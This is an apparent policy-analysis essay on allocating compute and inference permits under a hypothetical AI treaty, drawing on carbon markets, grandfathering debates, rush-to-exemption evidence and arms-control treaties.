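The European Union's carbon market opened in 2005 with much worse data. Governments had no verified emissions figures for most sites, so they relied on forecasts and on what companies told them. They also had to give away at least 95% of the permits. In the spring of 2006 the first verified figures showed that companies had emitted several per cent less than their permits allowed. The permit price roughly halved within days, from about €30 a ton. It was close to zero by the end of 2007, because companies could not carry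 leftover permits into the next trading period.

Power companies still profited, because they had received most of their permits free but raised electricity prices as if they had bought them. In *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006), Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated that German and Dutch power companies passed on between 60% and 100% of the permits' market value. Point Carbon, a market research firm, forecast in 2008 that power companies in five countries would make windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion over the following five years.

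Since 2013, most European power producers have had to buy their permits at auction. Factories still get many free, under benchmarks based on the most efficient tenth of sites making the same product. Christoph reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47%, but the growth of wind and solar power and a long recession also contributed. Bayer and Aklin (2020) compared the covered sectors' emissions with an estimate of what they would have been without the market. They estimated that the market prevented emissions equal to about 3.8% of the EU's total between 2008 and 2016, when permits were cheap. The percentage cut within the covered sectors was larger.

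An AI regulator could easily repeat the over-allocation. Chip inventories would give it better data than Europe had in 2005, but they show how much computing a company could do, not how much it did. A company with half its chips idle would have an incentive to report them as busy to get more permits.

### The 1990 baseline

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set limits for developed countries as percentages of their 1990 emissions, with a few exceptions. Each country negotiated its own reduction factor in the formula: 0.92 for the European Union, 1.08 for Australia, and 1 for Russia and Ukraine.

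The date was in the past, so nobody could pollute more to raise their baseline. But Soviet industry had collapsed in the meantime. By the time the limits applied, Russia's emissions were about a third below their 1990 level and Ukraine's were down by more than half. Both had large surpluses for sale, which critics called "hot air" because a country that bought them could emit more without anybody else emitting less. Germany also benefited because East German factories had closed, and Britain because it was switching from coal to gas for other reasons.

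Computing grows so fast that an old baseline would be even more arbitrary. If a treaty began in January 2027 and used 2025 as its baseline, a company that had since grown from 10,000 chips to a million would get permits for 10,000. A baseline of December 2026 would fit the industry much better, but everyone would have anticipated it. The least bad choice is probably the last full quarter before governments announce that they are negotiating.

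### When the first owner doesn't matter

In theory, a regulator can give permits to anyone without changing who ends up using them. Suppose a permit sells for $10 million and a company has a training project that would earn $8 million per permit. If the company has no permits, it won't buy any. If it got them free, it earns more by selling them to somebody with a more valuable use. The project is cancelled in both cases, and the free permits only make the company richer. European power companies that got free permits raised their prices for the same reason, since using a permit meant giving up the chance to sell it.

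Hahn and Stavins, in *Why cap and trade should and does have appeal to politicians*, call this the "independence property" and trace it to work by the economists Ronald Coase and David Montgomery. It lets politicians use free permits to win support without weakening the cap. Some good evidence for the property comes from Fowlie and Perloff (2013), who studied a market for nitrogen oxide permits around Los Angeles and found that a factory's free allocation had no significant effect on its emissions.

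The result depends on conditions that an AI market might not meet, such as no trader having *market power*. For example, a start-up might offer a leading laboratory $1 billion for enough permits to train a rival model. If the laboratory would earn only $300 million by using the permits but expects to lose $2 billion in sales to the rival model, it will keep them, and may not even use them.

Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, notes that governments rarely use tradable permits outside environmental and natural-resource law. Airport landing slots are one exception, and they are the closest match to AI because the airlines that trade them compete for the same passengers. In 1986 the US government let airlines trade the slots they already held at four crowded airports. At Chicago O'Hare, the two dominant airlines increased their share from about two-thirds to more than four-fifths over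 the next decade.

Independence also fails when regulators *update the baseline*, because using a permit now then earns a company more permits later. Airlines at many busy airports keep a slot for the next season only if they use it at least 80% of the time. In early 2020, some flew nearly empty planes to avoid losing slots, until regulators suspended the rule. AI companies under a similar rule could run pointless computations to keep their permits.

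*Thin trading* is a more ordinary problem. If only a handful of companies hold permits and a large run needs a hundred of them at once, a buyer may be unable to get enough at a reasonable price when it needs to start. Permits then tend to stay with the companies the regulator first gave them to.

### A permit scheme for inference

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose permits for running models but not for training them. They want to cut AI's energy use and help small companies compete, but they think a cap on training would harm research. The scheme would cover companies above a FLOP threshold. Each would receive free allowances measured in electrical power, such as ten one-megawatt allowances, and could use them, sell them or save them for later years. Bornstein and Bedi want the allowances to be free because companies might otherwise move abroad, a problem they call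 "AI leakage".

They reject a simple allocation by past use, citing evidence that it does less to encourage efficient technology. They also reject equal shares, which would force a company with hundreds of millions of users to turn customers away. Their formula is

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, perhaps averaged over two years. The benchmark is a number of watts per FLOP. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favour clean energy or punish past violations.

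Allowances still depend on past use because of how the scheme defines output. A company that exactly meets the benchmark gets enough allowances to repeat its recent computing, and if it doubles its computing, it will eventually get twice as many. The scheme therefore limits electricity per FLOP much more than it limits total FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and bring total FLOP down, but this works only if the regulator keeps the benchmark stricter than what the average company achieves.

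They also offer a proof that trading reduces computing. In their model, a company's gain from each extra FLOP shrinks at a rate set by *k*, and each FLOP costs *a* to run. Without permits, the company uses (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) FLOP. If permits cost *b* per FLOP, it uses (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1)). With *k* = 1 and a permit price equal to the running cost, the company uses 29% fewer FLOP.

The size of the free allocation does not appear in either expression, so the proof assumes the independence property. But the proof treats each company's allocation as fixed, while the paper's formula updates it. Suppose the benchmark is 90% of average use, as in one existing carbon scheme the paper mentions. An average company would then get back nine-tenths of an allowance for each one it used and, ignoring the delay, would cut its computing by about 5% instead of 29%.

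A newcomer with no past output would get no free permits under the formula and would have to buy them from the companies it wants to compete with. Europe's carbon market keeps a reserve of free permits for new entrants, and this scheme would need one too.

Inference permits could still be useful in a treaty that exempts existing models, because a fixed supply would make it expensive for Heron's owner to use more computing on each answer. The supply would have to be truly fixed, though, and the rule that lets owners save permits would have to be dropped, because an owner could save them for years and use them all on a single dangerous task.

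### Plan A's auction

Under Plan A, permits to build robots or computing capacity are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", according to the central passage quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). Governments would pay out the revenue to everyone as a Citizen's Dividend. Growiec and colleagues compare this to a tax on capital combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies pay before they build anything. But the companies would still own the machines, so the policy would spread the income from AI without spreading control over it.

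According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the cap lets production of robots and computing grow fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is limited to 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, a robot permit costs around $200,000, and the dividend is $45,000. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising their podcast's interview with Kokotajlo, say the aim is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year.

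These figures are roughly consistent. A dividend of $45,000 for about 345 million Americans comes to $15.5 trillion a year. If the robot limit had quadrupled to 80 million in a year, companies would have bought 60 million new permits for about $12 trillion, or $200,000 each. Robot permits would then fund most of the dividend, and computing permits would have to fund the rest. The reviewer expects robot permits to cost more than $200,000 under Plan A's assumptions. These figures assume an imagined economy that grows by about 80% a year, so they don't show what an auction would raise today.

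Companies would need permits to *build* computing capacity, so they apparently would not have to buy permits for chips they already own. Those chips would also become more valuable once new ones needed a permit. This implicit exemption would be worth a lot in the first year or two, but it would soon become trivial because of the growth Plan A allows. The United States has perhaps 36 million H100-equivalents now, less than 1% of its limit for 2032.

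An auction avoids the worst faults of free allocation, because nobody can earn permits by inflating a baseline and newcomers pay the same price as established companies. But the richest companies can still outbid everybody else. A group of north-eastern US states limits each bidder in its carbon auctions to a quarter of the permits on sale. An AI auction would need a similar limit on the permits a company holds, as well as on those it buys.

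### How computing differs from carbon

A carbon market has thousands of participants. Even the first stage of the sulphur programme, which covered only the dirtiest plants, involved 61 utilities. By contrast, five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and only a few firms build frontier models. A compute market would therefore normally have little trading and participants with market power.

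Many of the buyers and sellers would also have security motives. An economist would expect China to buy American permits whenever Chinese companies could make better use of them, but the US government would be very unlikely to sell. It has already tried to set quotas on political grounds. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, issued in January 2025, left close allies almost unrestricted and limited most other countries to around 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* argues that such caps sometimes defy market logic and are likely to become obsolete. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

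If rival states refuse to trade permits, each is stuck with its initial share. The independence property then no longer applies, so negotiators will fight over the allocation formula much harder than they did for carbon permits.

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but the danger from computing depends on how much of it goes into one model. A single training run of 10^27 FLOP uses as many permits as a thousand runs of 10^24 FLOP, but it may produce a model that nobody can control, while the smaller runs produce modest ones. A regulator would therefore need to cap each run as well as the total, or require more permits per FLOP for bigger runs.

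Sulphur dioxide was an intermediate case, because it harms people downwind. Critics feared that trading would create local "hot spots" of pollution. Schmalensee and Stavins report that no significant ones appeared, although later research suggested that the programme would have done more good if each permit had covered fewer tons in places where pollution did more damage. The sulphur result is weak evidence about AI, where a company has a strong commercial reason to gather permits for one enormous training run.

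In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo warns against a few executives, or one president, controlling vast numbers of highly intelligent AIs, even if the models work as intended. Trading normally moves permits to whoever will pay the most, which is its main advantage for carbon but a serious drawback for compute, because it can concentrate control. Inspectors, however, would prefer to have few sites to watch. Having many companies hold permits but use them in a small number of monitored data centres could address both Kokotajlo's concern and the inspectors' preference.

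Finally, a unit of computing can do more each year as algorithms improve, while a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 80 units will allow as much next year as 240 would today. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to leave the company that received 48 permits with 16 after one year and about 5 after two, a far faster cut than any carbon market has made.

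### Fair shares for states

The choice of formula would matter most to governments. The table divides 100 permits among them, using the location of chips delivered since 2022 as a stand-in for past use.

| Rule | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Half by chips, half by population | 38 | 13.5 | 48.5 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |
| Equal share for each state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99 |

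Philosophers have debated the same choice for greenhouse gases since the early 1990s, and most reject shares based on past emissions. In *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991), Agarwal and Narain argued that the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon belongs equally to everyone, so each country's share should be proportional to its population. Peter Singer reached a similar conclusion in *One World* (2002), mainly because he saw no good reason why people who had used more than others should be entitled to keep doing so. Henry Shue (1993) argued that it is unfair to ask poor people to give up necessities so that rich people can keep luxuries.

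Applied to AI, these arguments favour states with few chips, which had no part in building dangerous models but would suffer as much as anyone from a catastrophe. If the world can tolerate only so much risky training, the benefits of that training arguably belong to everyone who bears the risk. Allocating permits by past use would also lock in an advantage that came partly from export controls, which kept other countries from buying the chips they wanted.

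A minority of philosophers defend some grandfathering. Luc Bovens, in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011), compares emitters to people who farmed unclaimed land when there was plenty for everyone. He argues that they invested in good faith, and that it would be wrong to ignore this once land becomes scarce. Carl Knight, in *Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (2014), argues that people whose homes, jobs and cities depend on high emissions lose more when they cut back to a given level, so they have a claim to somewhat higher emissions than people who are otherwise in a similar position. Knight thinks this applies especially between rich countries and should be one consideration among several.

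Chip owners can improve on Bovens's argument in one respect, because they paid for their chips, whereas nobody made the atmosphere. That gives them a good claim to the chips but a weaker one to a permit, which is a share of a limit that did not exist before the treaty. They would also find it harder to argue that they acted in good faith, because AI developers have warned for years about catastrophic risks from their own products.

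Knight's argument applies much better to inference than to training. A country whose hospitals and offices run on existing models would lose a great deal if most of its data centres had to close, but nobody depends on a model that hasn't been trained. A treaty could reasonably base inference permits on past use for a few years and auction the training permits. Christoph would spend part of the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. By contrast, a comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that Plan A would pay non-Americans a smaller dividend, a choice made for plausibility.

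Governments will probably choose how to share out permits based more on self-interest than on philosophy. The reviewer of Plan A considers robot quotas the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because China has far more robots than the United States. The United States would object to quotas based on existing numbers, and China would lose some of its lead if quotas were based on population. The United States has the lead in chips, so a deal that used existing numbers for both would favor it on chips and China on robots. The reviewer suggests leaving robots for a later agreement, which would be simpler but would give up the chance to trade one for the other.

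The half-and-half row in the table resembles a compromise from climate talks called "contraction and convergence". Shares start close to past use and move towards equal shares per person over an agreed number of years, while the total shrinks. American negotiators could accept the initial shares, and everyone else could accept the equal shares that follow. The schedule would have to be short, because exempt chips wear out within a few years and a thirty-year transition would amount to permanent grandfathering.

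Shares that never change may lead a dissatisfied party to leave the agreement, as happened in naval arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty set battleship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, roughly in line with their existing fleets. Japan had asked for a larger share, and many of its naval officers saw the ratio as humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, and by 1937 it was free to build without treaty limits.

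## Whether exemptions reward those who raced ahead

A company that expects permits in proportion to its past use has a reason to inflate that use. An exemption for existing models gives developers a similar reason to finish models early. This charge against grandfathering rests on three premises:

- Developers expect a cut-off date and an exemption for whatever they finish before it.
- An exempt model is worth more once the rule stops rivals from training a better one.
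- Developers who learn of the rule in time can speed up.

If all three hold, announcing a treaty accelerates the training it is supposed to stop. Kaplow sees particular room for such a rush when a reform starts after a delay and exempts what investors build in the meantime. The draft by Scher and colleagues would work this way, because people could keep using any model created before it entered into force.

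### When haste pays

Suppose Heron's owner expects to finish a successor in twelve months. By renting extra chips and cutting its testing short, it could finish in six, at an extra cost of $100 million. Haste matters only if the cut-off falls between those two dates, so the owner gains by hurrying if

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of a cut-off in that window, *V* is the value of having an exempt successor and *C* is the cost of haste. If the successor would earn $500 million a year for five years, because nobody may train a better one, *V* is $2.5 billion. At a 10% chance, hurrying is worth $250 million. The owner would hurry at any chance above 4%.

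A drafter can change the answer by backdating the cut-off, ending the exemption early or charging for it. The condition then becomes

*p* × *q* × (*T* × *a* − *F*) > *C*

where *q* is the chance that a hurried model qualifies, *T* is how many years the exemption lasts, *a* is the yearly profit and *F* is the fee.

| Rule | Expected gain from haste if *p* is 10% | Expected gain if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
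| Five-year exemption | $250 million | $1,250 million |
| Exemption that expires after one year | $50 million | $250 million |
| Five-year exemption for a $2 billion fee | $50 million | $250 million |
| Backdated cut-off, with a 5% chance that negotiators abandon it | $12.5 million | $62.5 million |

If rushing costs $100 million, a one-year limit or a $2 billion fee deters it when a treaty is very unlikely, but not when the chance of a treaty reaches 50%. Only the backdated cut-off works in both cases, and it depends on developers believing that negotiators will keep to the date. At a 50% chance of a treaty, the owner would rush if it saw more than an 8% chance of negotiators giving way.

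The owner's cost of rushing doesn't include the harm to others if shortened testing misses a dangerous fault. Rushing can therefore be profitable for the company even when it is bad for everyone else. The gain would shrink if rivals also rushed, because more exempt models would mean more competition. If their models cut the successor's profit to $150 million a year, rushing would no longer be profitable at a 10% chance of a treaty.

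### How well the premises fit AI

The first premise is weak for a global treaty today. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, so few companies can be planning their training around it. The premise would become much stronger during serious negotiations, which can last more than a decade, as those in Geneva over the Chemical Weapons Convention did.

The EU's AI Act has already provided a small test of whether exemptions make companies rush. Companies had known for a year that the Act's grace period would cover only general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August and GPT-5 on 7 August. Releasing them a few days earlier would have qualified them for the grace period, so OpenAI apparently didn't think it was worth much. That is unsurprising, because the grace period only delayed duties such as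 documentation and risk assessment. An exemption from a ban on training would be worth far more. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they brought other releases forward.

Kaplow supports the second premise, pointing out that when a ban covers only new manufacturers, existing ones may end up better off than before because the ban protects them from competition. A training cap would also keep exempt models up to date for longer, an effect he doesn't discuss. But the premise is much stronger for the best few models than for the rest. Dozens of models already exceed the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, so a company that rushed out one more mediocre model would gain little.

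A shortage of computing power wouldn't prevent a rush to qualify for an exemption. A tenth of the chips that OpenAI probably had at the end of 2025 could perform 10^27 FLOP in under six months, about ten times the level that the largest runs probably passed that year. Companies might need less time if the rule let them declare a partly trained model finished.

But the leading laboratories are already racing each other for customers, which limits how much faster they can go. To speed up one training run, a laboratory would have to take chips from paying users or from experiments for later models. A treaty could therefore speed laboratories up only modestly, or it could do so mostly by leading them to skip safety tests, which would be worse than ordinary acceleration.

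### Rushes before other deadlines

Some of the most careful evidence of rushing comes from studies of American landowners. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, and the Endangered Species Act restricts logging where it lives. Lueck and Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), compared more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina using data from 1984 to 1990. Owners closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to cut their trees and cut them at a younger age. Using a survey, Zhang (2004) estimated that landowners were 25% more likely to log if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile.

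List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) studied building near Tucson, Arizona, on land that the government might protect for a rare owl. In their preferred estimate, the threat of protection brought development forward by about a year. These landowners were trying to escape a rule rather than win a privilege over their rivals, so the studies test the third premise better than the second.

Gun makers had both motives in 1994, when Congress banned the manufacture of certain semi-automatic weapons but let people keep and resell those already made. *Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) found that production of the weapons more than doubled that year, to about 200,000. Prices rose by roughly half before the ban and then fell back, partly because manufacturers had made so many of the guns. Speculators who expected the exempt guns to become scarce were disappointed, but the extra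 guns remained in circulation.

A proposal that fails can have a similar effect. After the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012, President Obama called for new gun controls, which Congress rejected. Levine and McKnight (2017) estimated that Americans bought about 3 million more guns than usual in the following months. Some buyers probably feared crime rather than new laws, so not all of the increase was a rush to beat a deadline.

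The figures for building permits are more dramatic but less carefully analysed. A property-tax exemption for New York City developers was due to expire in June 2015. The city authorised about 20,500 new homes in 2014, 56,500 in 2015 and 16,300 in 2016. The average for 2015 and 2016 was well above the 2014 level, so developers may have sought extra permits as well as getting planned ones earlier. However, these are raw counts with no comparison city, and permits don't always lead to buildings.

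The closest evidence from AI concerns chips. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion of the chips were due that year and the rest in 2024. In October the US government announced controls that would take effect after 30 days, but within a week it told Nvidia that the rules for its main AI chips applied immediately. The buyers had correctly predicted the controls, but many of their chips were due after the rules took effect.

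ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, also sold more to China as controls tightened. China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Part of the increase came from orders that ASML had been unable to fill earlier.

A treaty's drafters could copy the American government's change of date, or go further and choose a date before the announcement. Massachusetts zoning law, which Shavell quotes, protects buildings begun and permits issued before the first public notice of a hearing on the new rule, so a builder who learns of the plan from the notice is too late to qualify. Someone with an inside source could still rush to start before the notice, and AI companies would probably hear about treaty talks well before the public.

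### What economists say about exempting past investors

Kaplow compares relief from a change in the law with flood relief. If people expect the government to pay for flood damage, they build too much on flood plains. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief if regulators find its product dangerous will invest too much in it. Without relief, a 30% chance of a ban would make the manufacturer more cautious, and Kaplow counts that caution as a benefit.

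In some cases he would make a rule retroactive. If a product was always dangerous and regulators have only just found out, holding its maker liable for past harm gives companies a reason to look for dangers early. If the product became harmful because circumstances changed, the maker caused no earlier harm to be liable for. An AI model that could always help someone make a weapon fits the first case, while one that became dangerous because someone else published better agent software is closer to the second.

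Shavell defends exemptions with a calculation. Suppose an old safety device leaves a 7% risk of a $700,000 accident, for an expected loss of $49,000. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the risk to 5%, which cuts the expected loss to $35,000 but brings the total cost to society to $55,000. Society is better off if the owner keeps the old device. If the accident would cost $900,000, the old device's expected loss rises to $63,000. A better device that costs $22,000 and lowers the risk to 4% would bring the total to $58,000, so the owner should replace the old one.

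The same reasoning applies to withdrawing a model. If withdrawal would cost the owner and users $1 billion and the feared catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, withdrawal is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can reliably measure such small chances, which is a serious problem for Shavell's method. Still, the method suggests exempting models according to how dangerous they are rather than exempting everything finished by a certain date.

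Shavell also counts the resale value of old equipment as a reason to exempt it less often. A withdrawn model's weights have no lawful resale value, but the chips that ran it can run another model the next day. An owner who claims to have lost the data centre's income as well as the model is therefore overstating the loss.

Kaplow and Shavell disagree about whether people should plan for legal change. Shavell replies to Kaplow that a regulated company has to install whatever equipment the current standard requires, so expecting a later exemption can't distort its choice. His argument holds for a factory required to install a particular smoke scrubber, but not for a frontier developer, which mostly decides for itself how large a model to train and how soon. Kaplow's worry that expected exemptions encourage overinvestment therefore applies almost fully to AI.

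Shavell notes that a firm might enter a harmful activity early to obtain exempt status, and concludes that lawmakers should exempt less often than his basic model suggests. He also wants exemptions to end if the gains from compliance grow over time, as they did with power plants, but he sees little need for an end date on the exemption for a house built too close to the road. An exempt AI model is more like the power plant, since other people's software can make it more dangerous each year.

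Kaplow would leave most of the risk of legal change to private insurance and to shareholders who spread their money across many companies. A later article, *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (Shavell 2014), argues that such insurance is largely unavailable, because a new law causes losses to many policyholders at once, and therefore favours softer changes in the law. A cap on AI training would hit laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers together. But the owners of a large listed company can spread their risk by holding other shares, so the argument applies better to employees and small suppliers than to the laboratories.

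Where relief is justified, Kaplow usually prefers compensating the owner over exempting the product, because compensation at least takes the dangerous product out of use. But a promised payment would give Heron's owner as much reason to rush as an exemption worth the same amount.

### Three treaties and three ways to treat existing weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified. The treaty opened for signature 18 months after that date, so no country could gain that status by testing quickly.

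The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's backdated cutoff stopped countries from rushing to qualify as nuclear-weapon states, but it did not stop the spread of weapons outside the treaty. India called the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory, refused to join and tested a device in 1974. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined but later left. Even so, around 190 states accepted the treaty, and most of them agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons while a few others could keep theirs.

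The five nuclear-armed states recognised by the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty promised to negotiate disarmament, but the treaty set no limit on their arsenals in the meantime. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 40,000 warheads between them in 1968 and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. An AI treaty that exempted existing models without limiting their improvement would have the same flaw. Anger at the slow pace of disarmament helped persuade 122 countries to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

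The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the parties keep battle fleets in a ratio near their existing strength, but required them to scrap many older ships and stop most new construction. The American opening proposal listed the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* for scrapping as an unfinished ship, although Japan had commissioned it a few weeks before the conference opened. Japanese schoolchildren had donated money for the ship, and Japan refused to give it up.

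The negotiators let Japan keep *Mutsu* and, in compensation, let the United States complete two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. The tonnage limits rose by 5%, from 500,000 to 525,000 for the United States and Britain and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan. Allowing one nearly finished ship led to looser limits for all three navies, and exempting a nearly finished AI model could easily loosen the limits for all developers in the same way.

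All five naval powers at the conference joined and mostly kept to the battleship limits for more than a decade, but they moved part of their rivalry to cruisers, whose number the treaty didn't limit. Japanese resentment of the ratio contributed to the treaty's end, although Japan's expansion in China and its naval officers' growing political power probably mattered at least as much.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, allowed no member country to keep a stockpile. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of it had been destroyed. Russia and the United States missed the final 2012 deadline by years. However, countries need not declare weapons they buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. This exemption, like one for published model weights, spares governments a duty that would be very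 hard to carry out.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and gives none of them a special right to keep chemical weapons, so it has caused much less resentment than the NPT. Compliance has been worse than the destruction figures suggest. Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

| Treaty | Existing weapons | Participation | Resentment | Later compliance |
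|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states keep theirs | Nearly universal, but three nuclear-armed states never joined | High and lasting | Most states without weapons complied; North Korea left |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Fleets kept near existing ratios, with many ships scrapped | All five powers at the conference | High in Japan | Good for battleships until the mid-1930s |
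| Chemical Weapons Convention | Owners destroy everything declared | Nearly universal | Low | Declared stocks destroyed late; Syria used weapons after joining |

These cases don't prove that equal treatment produces better treaties. Military planners already saw chemical weapons as less useful than other weapons, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most American stocks in 1985, long before the convention. The nuclear powers have never been willing to give up their arsenals on similar terms. Governments that consider their best AI models essential to their security or economy would probably behave more like the nuclear powers.

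### Exemption as the price of agreement

Defenders of exemptions argue that those in the lead may refuse any deal that takes away what they have, and that if an exemption is needed to get the United States and China to sign, some unfairness is better than an uncontrolled race.

Part of MIRI's case for joining the coalition is that members could keep using AI. They would have access to the coalition's monitored clusters for beneficial uses, and richer countries would help cover poorer countries' costs. Without new chips, outsiders would struggle to run even existing high-end models at a competitive price. They would also face trade restrictions and, if they pursued superintelligence, possible sabotage. A government that mainly wants to use AI, as most do, would be better off joining.

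This is a good reason to keep existing models running, but it doesn't show that their owners need a free or permanent exemption. Customers can use a model just as well if its owner pays a yearly fee. The offer also doesn't require an exemption for models finished after talks begin. A cut-off on the day before the announcement would let leaders keep what they had when talks began, and they would have little reason to object to losing models they didn't yet have.

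Access to chips could also provide much of the inducement without any special treatment for old models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that only states with a certified system of AI regulation be allowed to import the most advanced chips. He notes that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each item controlled by nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat of losing access to chips is therefore more credible than most trade threats. It works much better on importing countries than on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

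Kaplow warns that compensating or exempting a reform's opponents can help bad reforms pass as well as good ones, and that the benefits go mainly to people with political influence. If companies learn that governments protect those who would lose most from a reform, they have more reason to grow so large that governments cannot ignore them. An AI laboratory with hundreds of millions of users is in a strong position to demand an exemption, partly because it grew so quickly before anyone regulated it.

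Some exemption is probably still necessary. Scher and colleagues expect a treaty only if world leaders become frightened of superintelligence. A frightened government might accept a halt to training, but it would be much harder to tell the public that a service they use every day will shut down within days, especially if the government's own experts think the service is fairly safe.

### A lead that nobody may close

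In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a treaty that froze training but exempted existing models, the American lead could last for decades. China would have to accept having weaker AI than the United States, when it could otherwise have expected to reach the level of existing American models by the following year.

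Scher and colleagues list giving up America's technological lead as one drawback of their agreement. American companies would keep the better models but couldn't move further ahead, while Chinese companies couldn't catch up through larger training runs. Whether Beijing would accept this depends on how much the gap matters to it. A six-month gap between two models may matter little for writing software or answering customers, but it could matter a lot in cyberwarfare.

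MIRI's terms would also make it hard for a dissatisfied member to leave. A withdrawing state would have twelve months to help neutralise its large clusters, and others could still act against it if it then raced towards superintelligence. When Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty, it gave two years' notice and kept its fleet. MIRI's stricter rule makes a sudden breakout less likely, but a government that can't leave easily will bargain much harder over the terms of joining.

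Companies with existing models would have a similar advantage over their rivals. Suppose three laboratories had the only models good enough for some valuable kind of work when the cap began. No newcomer could lawfully train a comparable model, so the three could raise prices or refuse to serve a competitor. MIRI's proposed ban on importing AI services from non-member countries would strengthen their position, because those services could otherwise undercut companies that bear the cost of compliance.

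Open-weight models limit this power. Anyone with enough chips could host DeepSeek-V3, so no company could charge much more for a model that was only slightly better. The limit is weakest for the most capable closed models, which can do work that no open-weight model can. It would also weaken if the regime made it hard for newcomers to get large amounts of computing.

The exempt companies would then have a reason to defend the cap after it had stopped being useful. If safety researchers solved the problems that had justified it, a laboratory with one of the three best models might still lobby against letting others train. It would want to train a successor itself, so it might well prefer a licence that only existing owners could get.

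Competition authorities could require exempt owners to sell access to rivals on the same terms as to anyone else. An exemption that ends after two or three years unless the owner passes new tests would let the regulator revise those terms regularly. A yearly fee would recover some of the profit from the ban on new rivals, and governments could spend it on the shared clusters that MIRI wants to offer poorer members. The fee would have to rise with the owner's profits, because nobody can know before the cap begins how much an exempt model will be worth.
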